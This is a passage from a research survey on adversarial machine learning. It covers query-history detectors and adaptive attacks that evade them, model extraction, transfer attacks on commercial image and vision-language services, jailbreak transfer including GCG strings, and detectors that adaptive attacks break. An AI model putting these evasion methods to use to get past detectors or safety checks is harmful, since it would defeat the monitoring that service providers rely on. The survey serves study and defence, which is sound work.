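| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
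| 0.5 | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 44.5% |

In this model, the spread of the attacker's queries affects the limit much more than the false positive rate does. Accepting a hundred times as many false alarms raises the limit by at most six percentage points. These are upper limits, so a real detector could do worse. The formula that Hooda and colleagues give for pictures with many values is much weaker. It counts a query as missed only if the noise exceeds 0.5 in every value, although a change of that size in one value would be enough for the detector to miss it.

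They also prove a theorem for any detector whose similarity measure changes smoothly with the picture. The limit on detection again falls as the attacker's noise increases and rises as harmless pictures get farther apart. A service whose customers send varied photographs can therefore use a looser threshold than one that receives stills from a few cameras.

Hooda and colleagues then tested Blacklight and PIHA, a detector that compares hashes of a picture's colours. They measured false alarms mostly on a million pictures at a time, and detection on noisy copies of 100 pictures. For both detectors, every threshold that caught more attack queries also raised more false alarms, and stronger noise worsened this trade-off. On ImageNet, both did poorly once the noise had a standard deviation above 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about two and a half brightness steps.

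An attacker also faces a trade-off. Queries that are farther apart are harder to detect, but they give a less accurate estimate of the gradient, so the attack needs more of them or fails. The theorem does not account for the extra queries or the failures, so only trials can show whether an attacker can avoid detection and still complete the attack.

### Replies to adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks have defeated several of these detectors, including Blacklight and PIHA. Later detectors are designed to rely on something that an attacker cannot easily change while still learning from the model's answers.

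Park and colleagues argue that spreading queries out leaves the angles between successive changes the same, because random patterns remain at right angles to each other whatever their size. In their tests, four versions of an adaptive attack succeeded 75% to 98% of the time against Blacklight. Against the angle detector, three never succeeded and the fourth succeeded 5% of the time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues reply that an attacker who keeps each query far enough from its closest match still cannot hide the pattern of the whole sequence. They report that the same kind of adaptive attack succeeded 4.08% of the time against their detector, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA.

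Lee and colleagues make the comparison less predictable by choosing fragments at random and sometimes rounding a value up instead of down, so an attacker has more trouble finding the threshold. Their detector can also use a looser similarity threshold, because the test on the scores should remove the extra false alarms.

These results are encouraging but probably too favourable. The adaptive attack in the first two comparisons came from research on detectors that look for a single close match. The newer detectors don't depend on such a match, and an attacker who knew that they use angles or a graph would try something else. Park and colleagues did test one such attacker, who inserted harmless pictures, and their detector failed until they added the filter.

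### Model extraction and other causes of structured traffic

Some people send structured queries to copy a model rather than to find an adversarial example. In this practice, called model extraction, they send a service many inputs and train a copy of its model on the answers. They may want to avoid paying for the service or to sell a competing one.

Some extraction methods produce near-duplicate queries. In one that Hooda and colleagues describe, the attacker takes an earlier picture, changes it slightly in the direction that most increases the error of their copy of the model, and asks the service for the label. Hooda and colleagues report that SEAT, a stateful detector for extraction, can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. Li and colleagues found that PRADA, another detector designed to catch extraction, also flagged adversarial attacks, after 111 to 115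 queries.

An alarm from either kind of detector is therefore weak evidence of what the sender wants. The rest of the cluster may help to show this, because a search for an adversarial example converges on one picture, while someone extracting the model needs to learn about every class and should produce many small clusters around different pictures.

Other extraction methods use inputs that have little in common and look harmless one by one. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, study language models, whose attackers may send questions drawn from Wikipedia text or built from a template. Their detector compares 1,500 recent queries with samples of earlier harmless traffic. It converts each query into an embedding and calculates

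average similarity among recent queries + average similarity among earlier queries − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

If both groups contain the same mixture of subjects, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages were 0.60 within each group and 0.55 between them, the result would be 0.10. The detector raises an alarm when the result is larger than is usual for two samples of harmless traffic.

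Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack and harmless traffic. The detector flagged every set of 1,500 queries that came entirely from an attacker and 0.3% of the harmless sets. It flagged 93.7% of the sets in which a tenth of the queries were attack queries, and 59.0% when the share was a twentieth.

On the service with 10 million daily queries, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 20 false alarms a day, which is manageable. But an attacker would have to send 500,000 queries a day to make up a twentieth of the traffic, so the service would do better to examine accounts or groups of accounts separately. The harmless queries also came from public datasets, and the reference and test samples came from the same source. Real customers change their habits, and the start of the exam season could shift the mixture of questions as much as an extractor does.

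Zheng and colleagues describe another cause of near-duplicates, adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker gets free computing power by using a service's model for a task of their own. The attack doesn't require the model to misclassify ordinary images. For example, the attacker surrounds pictures of skin lesions with a patterned frame that makes an ImageNet classifier sort them by diagnosis. Labels such as "goldfish" and "tiger shark" then stand for one type of lesion. Finding the right frame takes many similar queries, and the detector that averages over 50 neighbours was also effective against this attack.

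Extraction can also help attackers make adversarial examples by letting them use the copied model as the surrogate in a transfer attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that stateful detection cannot catch an attack built entirely offline, because the query history contains no earlier versions of the example to compare.

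## Experiments on whether adversarial examples transfer between models

With a surrogate model, an attacker can do the whole search for an adversarial example on their own computer. In the constructed log, account 20417 sent 5,000 requests to make a model label a cat "dog". If the attacker had made that picture on a surrogate, the service might have recorded only one request, containing an ordinary-looking photograph labeled "dog", and a detector that searches the query history would have missed it. This attack works only if adversarial examples made on one model also fool another.

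### Measuring transfer

Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs of cats until a surrogate model labels them all "dog", then sends them to the target model. The target labels 30 of them "cat", 55 "fox" and 15 "dog". The transfer rate is 70% if any error counts (the misclassification rate) and 15% if only the chosen error, "dog", counts (the matching rate). If the target had already mislabelled 10 of the unaltered photographs, the attack would account for only about 60 of the 70 errors.

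*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the surrogate model, the target model, the data and other factors, so a transfer rate is hard to interpret without those details.

### Early results

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first transfer experiments, which used handwritten digits and tested both networks trained on the same data and networks trained on separate parts of it. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues attacked machine-learning services run by Amazon, Google and MetaMind. They generated inputs, had the service label them, trained a surrogate model on the labels and used the surrogate to make adversarial examples.

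Liu and colleagues tested transfer on ImageNet, using 100 photographs that five well-known networks all classified correctly. They gave each photograph a target label far from its real subject. When the attack aimed for any wrong label, adversarial examples made on one network fooled each of the others 61% to 95% of the time. When it aimed for the target label, it always succeeded on the network used to make the examples, but another network gave that label at most 4% of the time.

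These perturbations typically changed each value by about 23 brightness steps, nearly three times the 8 steps that viewers usually noticed in the experiment with bird pictures. Perturbations of less than 2 steps fooled the surrogate but did not transfer well.

Adversarial examples transferred much better when they were made using several surrogates at once. Liu and colleagues attacked four of the five networks together and tested the results on the fifth, which gave the target label 11% to 46% of the time. When the attack sought any wrong label, the fifth network classified at most 6% of the pictures correctly. A perturbation that has to fool four networks is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them.

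Liu and colleagues also sent their pictures to Clarifai, which they had not used to build the surrogates. Of the targeted examples made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the photograph and 18% received labels close to the target. For those made on one network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers had to judge closeness themselves because Clarifai used its own labels. For example, it labelled a viaduct altered to be classified as a "window screen" as "window, wall, old, decoration, design".

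### Why adversarial examples transfer

Networks trained on similar photographs probably learn many of the same predictive patterns, including non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes one of these shared patterns affects all the networks. Nakkiran's experiment supports this explanation, since his attack avoided patterns that networks share and almost never fooled a newly trained network.

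The networks' decision boundaries may also be in similar places. Liu and colleagues varied a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, the gradient of one network and a random direction at right angles to it, and mapped the label each of the five networks gave the resulting images. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline for every network, so a perturbation that moved the image out of that region for one network tended to do so for the others.

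Farther from the photograph, the networks gave different wrong labels, which helps explain why a specific wrong label is harder to transfer than an arbitrary one. Each map contained only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so moving along a single gradient would seldom reach the label an attacker wanted. One network had a small hole of wrong answers inside its correct region, and a perturbation just large enough to reach the hole would fool only that network.

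The same study found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to one another, even though their boundaries were similar. In high dimensions, two gradients can be almost at right angles and still be aligned enough for an attack to transfer. If the target is nearly linear around the picture and the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.05, a perturbation along the surrogate's gradient has to be 20 times as long as one along the target's own to have the same effect. A perturbation in a random direction in 150,528 dimensions would typically have to be nearly 400 times as long. This would explain why small perturbations transferred poorly and large ones transferred well.

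Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, emphasise two other factors: the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. They define complexity as how much the surrogate's error varies with small changes to the input or the model. If the error varies a lot, an attack may exploit a local peak that no other model has. A smoother surrogate has fewer such peaks, so the attack is more likely to move in a direction that also raises the target's error.

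### Commercial image services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested these ideas on image services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. The study used 36,000 adversarial examples made with 180 combinations of surrogate model, training method and attack. The main task was to recognise objects from ten ImageNet classes.

Scoring the answers was difficult because each service returns several labels from its own list. Amazon's service labelled a photograph of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore listed the labels that counted as correct for each class on each service, and ignored labels returned with low confidence. They counted an error if no correct label remained, and a match if the service gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. A single answer could contain both the correct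 label and the surrogate's wrong one.

| Service | Any error | Same wrong label as the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These are averages over strong and weak attacks, so they apply to an attacker who picks a method at random. Mao and colleagues warn against using them to rank the services, since other classes or ways of scoring could change the order. In these results, the order already depends on the type of error. Alibaba had the lowest rate when any error counted, but nearly the highest for matching the surrogate's label.

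The matches are weaker evidence than they seem against the earlier finding that errors chosen by the attacker rarely transfer. The surrogates had only ten classes, and a match required only that the service give the same wrong label as the surrogate, even if the attack had not targeted that label. Many of these errors may have been confusions between similar classes, which the service could easily make too.

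Several rules of thumb from laboratory experiments did not hold on the commercial services.

| Laboratory rule | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks transfer better than attacks with many steps | Confirmed |
| Simpler surrogates work better | Sometimes a network of medium depth worked best |
| The VGG family of networks makes the best surrogates | No family was best overall |
| A larger L∞ perturbation transfers better | L2 size mattered much more |
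| A larger lead in the surrogate's raw scores helps | The lead in probability was a better guide |

The result for simpler surrogates does not directly contradict Demontis and colleagues, because Mao and colleagues measured complexity by the number of layers, and a deep network could still have a smooth error surface. They also point out that the most complex surrogate in the earlier work had only two layers and got about 15% of the pictures right on their own task.

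Perturbation size may explain part of the advantage of one-step attacks. Under the same L∞ limit, the fast gradient sign method tends to produce a larger L2 perturbation than an attack with many steps, because it changes nearly every value by the full limit, while the other attack may leave some values almost unchanged. Across all the attacks, L2 size and error rate had a correlation above 0.8.

Mao and colleagues also tried random patterns that raised or lowered every value by a tenth of the brightness range. For each picture, they kept drawing patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. The resulting pictures caused errors 39.1% of the time on Google's service and 16.5% on Amazon's, well above the averages in the first table. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that L2 size matters. But noise this strong also makes a picture harder to recognise, so some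 of the errors may be due to general damage rather than the use of a surrogate. Testing the same amount of noise without selecting it on a surrogate would show how many. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that random noise was much less effective than their attacks and never produced the target label.

In later tests, attacks more often produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports success rates on Google's service from 23% for "parachute" to 61% for "bulldog", with a perturbation budget of 16/255. An attack succeeded if the target appeared anywhere in the service's list of ten labels, and "dog" counted as "bulldog". An older attack succeeded 0% to 26% of the time under the same rules.

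Small samples make such comparisons uncertain. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that its new attack on Baidu's service had a success rate at least 5% higher than rival attacks. The test used 60 photographs, so a lead of five percentage points would be a difference of three photographs.

### Making vision-language models misdescribe pictures

A vision-language model takes a picture and text and answers in words. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tried to make commercial models describe a different picture from the one they received. Their attack, M-Attack, uses three CLIP models as surrogates. At each step, it takes a random crop of the picture and alters it so that the surrogates' internal values move closer to those they produce for a target picture.

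Li and colleagues scored the attack by having the commercial model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. They then automatically rated how similar the two descriptions were on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.3 as a success. Under a stricter test, the description of the altered picture had to match all the keywords for the target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake".

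In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy repeated M-Attack on newer models and compared it with their own attack, VISTA-Proxy. All results in the table are for 100 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Model | Similarity above 0.3 | All keywords matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, 2025 | GPT-4o | 95% | 13% |
| M-Attack, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 11% |
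| M-Attack, 2025 | Claude 3.5 | 29% | 3% |
| M-Attack, 2026 | GPT-5 | 96% | 24% |
| M-Attack, 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 14% |
| M-Attack, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 1% |
| VISTA-Proxy, 2026 | GPT-5 | 93% | 19% |
| VISTA-Proxy, 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 16% |
| VISTA-Proxy, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 10% |

The second team had no reason to exaggerate the success of a rival attack, so its results are good evidence that M-Attack also works on the newer GPT and Gemini models. Other attacks lost more of their effectiveness on newer models. AnyAttack's success rate was 42% on GPT-4o in the 2025 test but 5% on GPT-5 in the 2026 test.

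The gap between the last two columns shows how much the result depends on scoring. A similarity of 0.3 suggests that the model detected something related to the target, while matching every keyword means that its output included all the main content. The lower threshold still seems to agree with human judgment, since people who checked 300 of the 2026 results agreed with the automatic verdict 93.7% of the time.

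Transfer success also depends on the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255, M-Attack succeeded on 82% of pictures for GPT-4o, 46% for Gemini 2.0 and 5% for Claude 3.5. With 4/255, the rates fell to 26%, 11% and 1%. The highest success rates therefore come from perturbations that a careful viewer has a fair chance of noticing.

Models that reason at length before answering were no safer in the 2025 test. M-Attack succeeded on 94% of pictures for OpenAI's o1. For Claude 3.7, it succeeded on 35% with extended reasoning and 37% without it. Li and colleagues suggest that each company's reasoning and ordinary models process pictures in much the same way, and that the reasoning works only on text. Longer reasoning may therefore not help if the model has already misidentified what is in the picture.

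VISTA-Proxy hides parts of the picture from Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, and records how the model's descriptions change. It then concentrates the perturbation on the parts that matter most, using eight image encoders (the parts of models that turn pictures into internal values) as surrogates. The attacker sends no queries to the commercial model until the adversarial example is ready.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested a version of the attack that queries the commercial model with partly hidden copies of the picture. This raised the success rates by only four to six percentage points and took 121 queries per picture. Those queries would leave a cluster of near-duplicates in the log, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection has little reason to use this version.

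Failed transfer attacks may leave a different trace. Li and colleagues examined failures of three earlier attacks and found that the models gave vague descriptions, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 6% to 76% of cases, depending on the attack and the model. A service that logs its answers could look for accounts that receive many such descriptions, although customers with poor cameras would get them too.

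*ADVEDM* (2025) reports an attack that aims to change how a model interprets particular objects in an image rather than the whole image. It used four CLIP-type encoders as surrogates to attack GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Both versions of the attack worked, but their success rates were roughly 20% and 30% lower than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the target.

### Jailbreak images that do not transfer

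A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 vision-language models, searching for single images that would jailbreak many models across many requests. The images rarely worked on models other than those used to make them. Transfer partly succeeded when two models had started from the same weights and differed only in the amount of training.

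*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation. In many open models, an encoder converts the picture to internal values, and a projector converts those values to a form that the language model can use. Each model learns its own projector, so this form differs from model to model. Perturbing the picture is therefore more like changing the language model's internal values directly than changing its input.

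They begin with two networks that compute exactly the same function, but whose H internal values differ by a random rotation. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. If an attacker instead adds the most damaging change to the internal values of the first, the same change affects the second by only a fraction of that amount. The average size of this fraction is about

√(2 / (πH)),

which is 1.2% for H = 4,096. The effect is also equally likely to help or harm the attack.

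Experiments on trained networks gave similar results. Among ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, pixel perturbations transferred, but perturbations of internal values mostly did not. In language models, perturbations of internal values transferred between 13 versions of one model that had slightly different training and closely aligned internal values, but not between independently developed models.

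Gupta and colleagues also bypassed the projector by directly optimising the values it passes to the language model. These attacks transferred, which suggests that the projectors had prevented transfer before. The experiments covered only models with a separate projector, and real networks differ from one another by more than a rotation.

This explanation cannot apply to every picture, since M-Attack fools GPT-5 without access to any of its internal values. The attacker's goal may explain much of the difference. To make a model misdescribe a picture, the perturbation only has to make the encoder process a cat as if it were a cake, and the rest of the model can then work normally. A jailbreak image has to make the language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, which may require a precise pattern of internal values that exists in only one model.

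Similarity between encoders probably matters as well. M-Attack searches for changes that affect several CLIP models in the same way, so it should work best on targets whose encoders respond to similar features. This could explain why the attack succeeds on 96% of pictures for GPT-5 and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the companies' training methods and defences may also differ, and the test cannot separate these causes.

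The two kinds of study also define success differently. A description that partly resembles the target picture is enough for a score above 0.3, while a jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer. Testing both goals with the same surrogate models, target models and budget would show how much of the gap comes from the goal itself.

### Transfer between text models

Text attacks do not depend on a model's private code, because every model receives the same characters. Gupta and colleagues searched for strings that jailbroke two vision-language models through text alone, then tested them on 14 others. A single string's success rate could range from 0% to 100%, depending on the target. Transfer seemed strongest between models built on the same language model. The search method, GCG, had earlier produced strings that also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

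These results concern jailbreaks and may not apply to edits that make a classifier give the wrong label. Whether attacks using invisible characters transfer should depend on the tokenizer, since some tokenizers discard those characters. Measuring transfer for synonym attacks also requires human readers to check that the edits preserve the meaning, because an edit that reverses it should change every accurate model's answer and would look like perfect transfer.

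### What a transfer rate can predict

A high transfer rate shows that an attacker with the same surrogate models could fool the tested version of the model on similar pictures, but not how often attackers do so. The rate may change if the service resizes or compresses pictures differently, uses other labels, or updates its model.

The choice of pictures also affects the result. Liu and colleagues used only photographs that all five networks had classified correctly, which makes it easier to attribute errors to the attack but leaves out the unclear pictures that customers also send. Even a representative sample of 100 pictures gives only a rough estimate. A measured rate of 9% is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 16%.

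An attacker can also beat the average transfer rate by selecting pictures. An attacker with five surrogates could make adversarial examples on four and send only those that also fool the fifth. Trying several pictures also raises the chance that one succeeds. Different photographs from one account need not look alike, so even the failed attempts might not form a near-duplicate cluster.

A provider can get a more relevant estimate by running several public attacks on a sample of its customers' pictures, with the customers' permission. It should also measure errors on the unaltered pictures and on copies with equally strong random noise. The result would still be a lower limit on what attackers could achieve, because someone may find a better method or surrogate. Testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with M-Attack alone, for example, would have given a success rate of 9%, but VISTA-Proxy reached 64% with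 the same budget.

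## Trials of detectors that examine one input at a time

A single-input detector accepts or rejects each request on its own, so it could catch even a transfer attack that leaves only one request in the log. Many of these detectors did well in their designers' tests but then failed against attacks designed to evade them.

### What the detectors look for

Some detectors are based on the assumption that adversarial inputs differ statistically from natural ones. For example, a perturbation might disturb the usual relationship between neighbouring pixels. These detectors measure such a property and flag images with unusual values.

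In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) assume that simplifying a picture removes the perturbation but keeps the visible content. They run the classifier on the original picture and on simplified copies, some with fewer brightness levels and some smoothed. They then add up the absolute differences between the probabilities for the original and those for a copy to get a score from 0 to 2. Suppose the original gets dog 0.97, cat 0.02 and fox 0.01, and a smoothed copy gets dog 0.08, cat 0.90 and fox 0.02. The score is 0.89 + 0.88 + 0.01 = 1.78. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the detector would flag this picture.

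Other detectors examine activations, the values that a network computes internally. They are based on the assumption that a picture of a cat altered to be labelled "dog" produces activations unlike those from pictures of real dogs. A simple version measures how many standard deviations each activation lies from its average for training pictures of dogs, then adds up the squares. If an activation averages 2.0 for dogs with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 2.5 adds 1 to the total and a value of 4.0 adds 16.

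A second classifier can also learn to separate ordinary pictures from adversarial examples. This works only if future attacks resemble the ones in its training data.

Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing against eleven attacks that were not designed to evade it. It caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on handwritten digits and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false positive rates of around 5%. On CIFAR-10, it caught every example from an attack that minimizes the L2 size of the perturbation but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, probably because larger perturbations survive the squeezing. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks evaded the detector with little visible distortion.

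### Why low confidence is a poor alarm

Low confidence is an unreliable sign of an adversarial picture. An attacker can avoid it by pushing the picture well past the decision boundary, and ordinary pictures can also have low confidence. The ImageNet classifier that Xu and colleagues used had an average confidence of only 75% on unaltered photographs.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked a detector that flags low-confidence answers. They used three datasets of small images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. With the threshold set to reject about 5% of harmless images, the detector accepted at least 97% of the adversarial examples.

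They also report the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial example looks more suspicious to the detector than a random harmless picture. Guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 2.7%, so in about 97% of such pairs the model assigned higher confidence to the adversarial example. An analyst who sorted the log by confidence would find these attacks among the highest-confidence answers.

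### Ten detectors re-tested

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They first used a strong attack not tailored to any detector, then attacks designed for each one. The table gives results for six of the detectors.

| What the detector uses | Attack that ignored the detector | Attack designed for the detector |
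|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" label | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always succeeded on digits, with perturbations 10% larger |
| A second network that reads inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Succeeded, with perturbations 34% larger |
| Rarely used patterns in the pixels | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |
| Closeness to the activations of training pictures | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on digits, with perturbations 86% larger |
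| Blurring | Corrected 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples | Succeeded, with perturbations no larger |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time, with perturbations about five times larger on CIFAR-10 |

A peculiarity of the digit dataset misled the designers of the detector based on pixel patterns. The images have borders that are almost always completely black, and the attacks had made some border pixels slightly brighter. The detector relied on this difference, so an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged.

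The last detector in the table did best. It runs the classifier on each picture about 30 times, switching off a different random set of internal units each time, and flags the picture if the outputs vary. Carlini and Wagner call it the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". It is harder to evade because an attacker has to find a perturbation that works on many versions of the network at once.

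Even so, the perturbations that defeated it on CIFAR-10 had an average L2 size of 1.1, or about five brightness steps per value. Carlini and Wagner describe them as imperceptible, but in the later experiment with bird pictures, people looking for tampering noticed changes of four steps more than half the time.

Keeping the detector's weights secret did not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the extra-label detector on separate data and attacked the copy, and 98% of the adversarial examples also fooled the original.

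### Why a designer's own attack may be too weak

Many designers now try to attack their own detectors, but this is difficult to do well because an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) describe a common problem in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. An attack that adds the two goals together may keep improving against a detector it has already fooled while the classifier still gives the right label. Their attack works on whichever of the two it has not yet fooled.

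The new attack was tested on four published detectors that no one had broken before. The table compares its success rates with those that the detectors' designers had reported, for an L∞ budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness steps) and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses that lure attackers into a recognisable pattern | 2% | 100% |
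| A second classifier that reads activations | At most 13% | 83% |
| Comparison with a network that sees a transformed picture | At most 9% | 93% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

The new attack succeeded every time against all four detectors at a budget of 8/255. The designers of the first two detectors confirmed that the adversarial examples worked. Bryniarski and colleagues tested the detector based on neighbouring pixels with part of its original program replaced by a small neural network, so this result is slightly less direct.

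### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting an attack is closely related to classifying the input correctly in spite of it, though detection sounds easier. In his theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each other picture within ε of x.

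Suppose an attacker turns x into x̂, changing it by at most ε/2. Tramèr uses the detector to build a classifier that always gives an answer:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the picture, return its label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for a picture that the detector accepts, and return that picture's label.

If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Call the picture it finds x′. By the triangle inequality,

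d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector is robust up to ε and accepted x′, so the label of x′ is also correct. The new classifier is therefore robust on x at distance ε/2.

For example, suppose ε is 8/255 and a pixel has a value of 120. The attacker can raise it to 124, and the search can then raise it to 128, which is still within eight steps of the original.

The search makes this classifier impractical. In a 32-by-32 colour picture, each of the 3,072 values has nine possible levels within four steps of the original, so there are about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to check. A search guided by the gradient would be much faster but might miss the accepted pictures.

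The theorem also holds in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of a picture that the classifier labels differently. This detector may also reject ordinary pictures on which the classifier is not robust.

### Checking claims of near-perfect detection

The theorem gives readers a way to check a detector's reported results. The detector's robust accuracy, counting rejected attacks as successes, is at least

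1 − (classifier's error rate + false positive rate + share of attacks missed).

Suppose a paper reports a classifier with a 5% error rate and a detector that misses 1% of attacks at a budget of 8/255, with 1% false positives. Together, they would have a robust accuracy of at least 93%, which implies that a classifier with 93% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. In 2021, the best known classifier reached about 79% on CIFAR-10 at that budget, so the paper would be claiming a breakthrough in robust classification, perhaps unintentionally.

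Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table gives four examples.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Lee and others, 2018 | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
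| Miller and others, 2019 | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Roth and others, 2019 | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, which probably explains the implausible figures. A detector with reported results modest enough to pass the check can still fail under a better attack.

A claim that fails the check may still be true. The implied classifier is allowed an enormous search, and nobody knows whether that makes robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts it, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. Results with mathematical guarantees fit his view. One detector had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, close to the 39% that one classifier had at 4/255.

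The theorem does not apply to adversarial patches if their size is measured by area. Two small patches in opposite corners combine into a change that only a large patch could cover, which violates the triangle inequality. The theorem also applies only to detectors that examine one input at a time, so it sets no limit on stateful detection.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose a detector that uses a second classifier, called a verifier. They start with a copy of the deployed model and train it to recover the original labels of adversarial examples designed to fool both models. The detector rejects a picture if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the deployed model's answer.

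The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each detector accepted when the attack was designed to evade that detector. The perturbation budget was 8/255 and the false positive rate was about 5%. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
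| Distance between activations | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Simple classifier that reads activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

The verifier is clearly better than the others but still accepts more than half of the attacks. This result is plausible by Tramèr's check, because the error rates on CIFAR-10 imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of about 30% at 4/255, far below the best known.

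Most of the improvement came from adversarial training. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, leaving it out raised the share of accepted attacks from 53.8% to 99.8%. The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier that flags inputs on which it disagrees with the deployed model. This fits Tramèr's argument that good detection requires something close to robust classification.

The protection did not carry over well to L2 attacks with a limit of 3.0. The verifier accepted about 95% of them on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but only 38% on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. The verifier was trained on changes of up to 8/255, which amount to an L2 size of at most 1.74 on a 32-by-32 image but up to 5.2 on STL-10's 96-by-96 images. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but not on STL-10, the L2 attacks were therefore larger than anything in the verifier's training.

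*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that checks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under an attack on both the classifier and the detector, robust accuracy was 20.7% to 23.4% at a 5% false positive rate.

Several other recent detectors have also faced adaptive attacks by their own designers:

- *USAD* (2026) applies a statistical test to groups of inputs.
- *GeoDetect* (2026) uses the geometry of a vision-language model's internal values.
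- *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the responses of such a model. Trained on one kind of attack, the detector also recognised others.
- *GraphRectify* (2026), also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, adapts a detector built for one network to another.

Independent adaptive attacks on these six detectors are hard to find, so the detectors' results are provisional. There is good reason for caution because, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), outside researchers in one study broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020.

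### Perplexity filters for text

Text detectors often measure perplexity, which is how improbable a language model finds a piece of text. The model estimates the probability p of each token, given the tokens before it. For n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n).

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 have a perplexity of 5.6. If each had a probability of 0.0001, as in a string of unrelated word fragments, the perplexity would be 10,000. In a 100-token review with a perplexity of 20, replacing one word with a synonym that is 100 times less probable raises the perplexity only to about 21, if the other probabilities stay the same.

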